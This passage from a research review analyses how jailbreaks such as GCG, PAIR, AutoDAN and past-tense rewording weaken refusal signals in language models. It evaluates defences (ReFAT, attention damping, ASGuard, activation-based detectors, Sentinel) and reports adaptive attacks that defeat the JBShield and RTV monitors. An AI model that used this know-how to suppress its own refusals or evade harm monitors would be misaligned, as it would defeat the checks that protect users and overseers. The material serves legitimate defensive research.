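A researcher now tests the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The harmful activation (4, 0) has a projection of about 2.8 onto it, and the harmless activation (0, 0) has a projection of 0. Patching the harmful projection into the harmless run gives (2, 2). The second coordinate is now above 1, so the model refuses. The diagonal combines the first coordinate, which reflects harm but doesn't affect the reply, with the second, which affects the reply but doesn't normally reflect harm, so it seems to carry a harm signal that causes refusal.

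Subtracting averages would have given (1, 0), and patching along that direction would have had no effect. The usual refusal direction is computed by subtracting averages, so it is less prone to this error than a direction found by searching for whatever changes the output, as in the work on cones.

Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether input text can move the activation along one of their independent directions. They searched for suffixes that would both make the model begin its reply by agreeing and lower the component along that direction. The suffixes lowered it substantially, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. But the search targeted this reduction, so the result doesn't show that other attacks cause it. Measuring the same component under PAIR, or under suffixes from a search that doesn't target it, would test that.

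*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found refusal-related features that become active only after an intervention. The researchers switched off a set of features to make models answer harmful requests, and some of those features had not been active on the requests. When the researchers switched off only the active ones, many answers turned back into refusals. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the inactive features must have become active after the researchers disabled the others. Their importance in the experiment is weak evidence of how the model refuses the same requests when nobody intervenes.

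### Larger models

The evidence for several refusal directions comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and much of it from models with 2 to 9 billion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, whose internal circuitry may be richer or more redundant. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions, but extending that trend to current frontier models would be a long extrapolation. Results also vary among models with under two billion parameters. In informal tests, erasing the best single direction removed most refusals in some of them and relatively few in others.

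Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a chain of thought before the answer disrupts simple steering of refusal. Measuring a direction at the end of the prompt could also miss a later loss, such as the refusal cliff described earlier.

To test this directly, researchers would measure how successful and failed attacks change the model's activations along the usual refusal direction and several independent ones. They would then restore the activations to their levels on the same requests without an attack, once along the usual direction alone and once along all the directions together. If both restorations blocked the same attacks without causing more refusals of harmless requests in the same format, one direction would be enough to describe the loss. For closed models, only the developers and people they give internal access to can run this test.

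## Do defences built on this account work?

If attacks succeed by weakening the refusal signal, then a defence that protects the signal, or makes refusal less dependent on it, should stop them without making the model much less useful. Such a defence also tests the account, but imperfectly. A model that refuses nearly everything will also resist attacks, so a fall in attack success is weak evidence unless needless refusals are measured too. A defence may also fail even if the account is right, because an attack can get a harmful answer in more than one way.

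### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues tried to make refusal less dependent on the usual direction. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while erasing the refusal component from its activations on some of them. The model can do well on those examples only by finding other grounds for refusing. The training loss is

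$$L = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the desired reply, $H$ is the activations, $R$ is the refusal components at all layers, and $p$ is the probability of erasing them. The last term rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training changes the activations, so the researchers recalculated the refusal direction every four steps. The finished model runs without erasure.

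They also trained models on the same examples with no erasure, which shows how much the erasure itself contributes. Each cell gives the attack success rate in the original model, after ordinary refusal training, and after ReFAT:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3% | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6% | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5% | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8% | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8% |
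| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9% | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5% | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5% |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5% | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5% | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9% |
| Refusal direction erased | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4% | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1% | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training hardly affected the success rate of GCG attacks, while ReFAT halved it in Llama and cut it by about three quarters or more in Mistral and Gemma. Against handwritten templates, ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement in Mistral and all of it in Gemma.

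The defence had small side effects. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. Llama and Gemma answered about the same share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions as before, while Mistral's share fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. But the training data included 150 other XSTest questions, so the models could be needlessly refusing other kinds of harmless questions more often.

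The last row of the table shows that refusal doesn't have to depend on a single direction. When the researchers erased the refusal direction in the trained Llama model, it often began its replies in a friendly, willing tone and then refused, so the training had affected more than the first few words.

ReFAT's success is weaker evidence that the original attacks worked by lowering the refusal signal, because methods that don't use the refusal direction gave similar protection. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for damaging changes to the residual stream, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same for the embeddings. In Llama, LAT cut GCG's success rate to 9.1% and CAT cut it to 11.8%, both slightly below ReFAT's 13.3%, though ReFAT did better against PAIR.

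Erasing the refusal direction still made the LAT model give harmful answers to 45.0% of requests and the CAT model to 36.5%. A model can therefore resist GCG even though its refusals depend heavily on that direction. Perhaps LAT and CAT make the signal along this direction harder to weaken, while ReFAT makes refusals depend less on it. Measuring the signal in each trained model under attack would test this.

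ReFAT also takes much less compute, with 1.5 forward passes for every one in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 11 for LAT and CAT. To justify erasing the refusal direction instead of searching for a damaging push, Yu and colleagues compared a push along that direction with 99 random pushes of the same length. They found that refusal directions from the last few layers came close to being the most damaging. But a random push in thousands of dimensions usually does little, so this was a weak test.

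*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training a model against a single internal change is too narrow. A model trained without any such changes learned its refusal examples fastest but stayed the most vulnerable. Training against one change per round helped somewhat, and training against several changes that caused different kinds of failure helped much more. A small set of changes worked about as well as the full set if it was varied enough. These results fit the evidence for several refusal directions. One of the paper's two measures tests models on the full set of changes, which may favour models trained on a varied selection, but the harmfulness of the models' replies showed the same pattern.

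### Damping the strongest attention

The defence in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* acts on the path from the suffix to the closing template tokens, and it requires no training. Attention heads move a vector from each user token to each template token. The defence takes the 1% of these vectors with the highest attention weights and multiplies them by 0.1. It does this for every prompt, so it doesn't need to detect whether the prompt contains a suffix.

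The researchers tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model. AlpacaEval in the table rates replies to everyday instructions:

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The earlier blocking tests couldn't separate the suffix's own contribution from the attention it takes from the request. Damping separates them better because it shrinks a vector without giving its attention weight to other tokens in that head. Most attacks still failed with damping, which suggests that the suffix's own contribution matters.

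The separation isn't perfect, because the top 1% of vectors can include some from the request itself. Shrinking the suffix's contribution also makes any remaining refusal component a larger share of the activation, and heads in later layers may then attend to the request more. Damping a random 1% of the vectors instead would show how much the selection matters.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence only on GCG. Handwritten attacks dominate attention much less, so damping would probably do less to stop them. If damping stopped them equally well, that would be evidence against the idea that it works by undoing this dominance.

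### Repairing particular heads

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) targeted a narrower weakness. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense sometimes gets a model to answer it when it would otherwise refuse. The researchers compared cases where the rewording worked with cases where the model refused both versions, and looked for attention heads that were important only when the rewording worked.

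Setting the output of these heads to zero lowered the attack's success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the attack, but most of its effect remains without them.

The full method, ASGuard, learns how strongly to scale each part of these heads' output, fine-tunes the model to refuse while the scaling is in place, and then removes the scaling. The last column shows refusals of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models find difficult to tell from harmful ones:

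| Model | Past-tense attack success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.2 points, so the models kept their general knowledge. But needless refusals rose sharply, so much of the protection may come from a greater general tendency to refuse.

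ASGuard can be compared with plain fine-tuning on refusals of past-tense requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, Llama's attack success rate was 21% and its needless refusal rate was 50.8%. When they made up 30%, the rates were 3% and 80.3%. Linear interpolation between these two results gives a needless refusal rate of about 72% at ASGuard's attack success rate of 8%, so ASGuard's 66.8% is only slightly better. For Qwen, the same rough calculation gives about 88%, so ASGuard's 70.5% is a clearer improvement.

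Training on past-tense requests also lowered GCG's success rate against Llama from 15% to 1%. The two attacks might share a mechanism, but a general increase in refusals would also lower the rate.

When Park and colleagues repeated their search for heads in the trained Llama model, they found only one of the original heads. But a probe could still detect a request's tense from several of the others, in some cases slightly better than before. The training seems to have changed how the model uses this information without removing it.

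### Reading the harm that an attack leaves behind

A detector checks a model's activations for signs of harm without changing the model's computation. It tests a different part of the account, the claim that the activations can still indicate harm after an attack has stopped the model from refusing.

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the model components whose readings on harmful and harmless prompts overlap least. It combines the strongest of these readings into one score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. The detector uses many components besides the heads that strengthen under attack, so its accuracy is weak evidence about those heads in particular.

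The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. They calculated it for harmful and harmless prompts separately and averaged the two, so 1 is perfect. This table gives the weighted average over ten datasets, with the model's own refusals as a comparison:

| Model | Its own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
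| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |

WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, scored 0.880. The detector beat WildGuard only on Llama-3-8B, and by a very small margin, but it needed no training of its own.

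The comparison with the models' refusals is more relevant to the mechanism. In all seven models, harm was easier to detect from the activations than from the refusals. The gap was largest on some of the attack datasets, such as SALAD-Bench, where Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector 0.976. Llama-2-7B was an exception on HarmBench's attack prompts, where the detector scored slightly lower than the model's refusals (0.797 against 0.832).

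Part of these scores may reflect the unusual wording of attacks, as with the earlier harm readings. The datasets are also half harmful and half harmless, unlike ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful prompts and 990 harmless ones.

### Choosing a reminder from internal scores

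Weng and colleagues use their recognition and refusal scores in Sentinel. Before the model replies, a classifier uses measurements from both stages to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Depending on the prediction, Sentinel either leaves the prompt unchanged or adds a reminder to be safe, helpful, or both.

The researchers tested it on jailbreaks that had previously worked, on harmless requests that the models had previously refused, and on ordinary harmless requests. The results are averages over eight models:

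| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Refusals of previously refused harmless requests | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5% | 85.2% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.2% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 26.6% | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
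| Sentinel, refusal only | 37.2% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Sentinel, both | 35.2% | 55.7% | 0.1% |

Using both scores reduced jailbreaks and needless refusals more than using either alone, which supports the view that recognition and refusal carry different information. A comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt text would also be useful, since it might choose reminders just as well.

Jailbreak success fell from 96.0% to 68.2% even when the reminder encouraged the models to be helpful. Part of every reminder's effect may therefore come from adding any text after the attack, perhaps because the new tokens take attention from the attacking ones. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would show how large this part is.

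### When the attacker knows the defence

Yu and colleagues ran attacks such as GCG and PAIR on the trained models, so the attacks could adapt to the training. The tests of damping, Sentinel, and Yin and colleagues' detector used existing prompts that were not designed to get past these defences.

JBShield monitors one direction associated with toxic content and another associated with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt if both signals are high. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some tests on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used attacks that took the defence into account, and the rate averaged 46.2% over five settings and reached 53.4%. A version of JBShield that also adjusts the activations did better, but up to 30.7% of attacks still succeeded. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not solve the problem.

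In nearly all of these attacks, one of the two monitored signals fell below its threshold, and the model still often gave a harmful answer. An attack aimed at a harm signal may therefore suppress it even when ordinary attacks do not. Yin and colleagues' detector could have the same weakness, because it depends on signals that the attacks in its benchmarks were not designed to suppress.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives a profile $f$ of 15 numbers. The distance from this profile to a group of ordinary prompts is

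$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average profile and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. A difference therefore counts for more where ordinary prompts vary little. If two unrelated numbers have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01, a difference of 0.05 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. It lets plain harmful requests pass, since the model should refuse those itself.

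With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts designed against JBShield. When attacks were designed to get past RTV, at most 7% succeeded, and the attacks took about 13 times as much computation. However, RTV missed more of the standard attacks than JBShield did. It caught 88% of GCG prompts (JBShield caught 98%), 72% of AutoDAN prompts (97%) and 58% of PAIR prompts (77%). All of these results come from a single model.

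Derya and Sunar attribute the 7% to a conflict between suppressing refusal and matching the profile of harmless prompts. This conflict isn't obvious, because harmless prompts also have a weak refusal signal. Matching 15 measurements at once may just be difficult, in which case a better search could succeed more often. Derya and Sunar also point out that other researchers have bypassed detectors that apply the same kind of distance to whole activations, and they leave open whether RTV would withstand a similar attack.

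The prompts designed against JBShield had cosines between those of harmless and harmful prompts at layer 18, but by layer 32 their cosines had moved back towards those of the harmful group. The refusal component's share of the activation seems to have partly recovered in the later layers, even though many of these attacks succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss keeps growing through the model. But an attack designed to get past a detector may have an unusual profile, and cosines can't show whether the refusal component itself recovered.

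Another approach is to train the model together with fixed probes, so that its activations continue to reveal harm under attack. This can make attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. In two small Llama 3.2 models trained this way, strong attacks suppressed the signals the probes monitored while harmful output continued. In the smaller model, the trained components still pushed the signal in the right direction, but the attack's opposing effect was far larger. In the larger model, the attack also weakened the trained components' push. These attacks changed the embeddings directly instead of the text, and the experiment covered only one trained model of each size.

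The failure of a harm detector is consistent with the account of refusal. If recognising harm normally leads a model to refuse, suppressing that recognition should make a harmful answer more likely. Such failures also show that a model can write a harmful answer without keeping a harm signal that these probes can detect, although it may still represent the harm in a form they miss.
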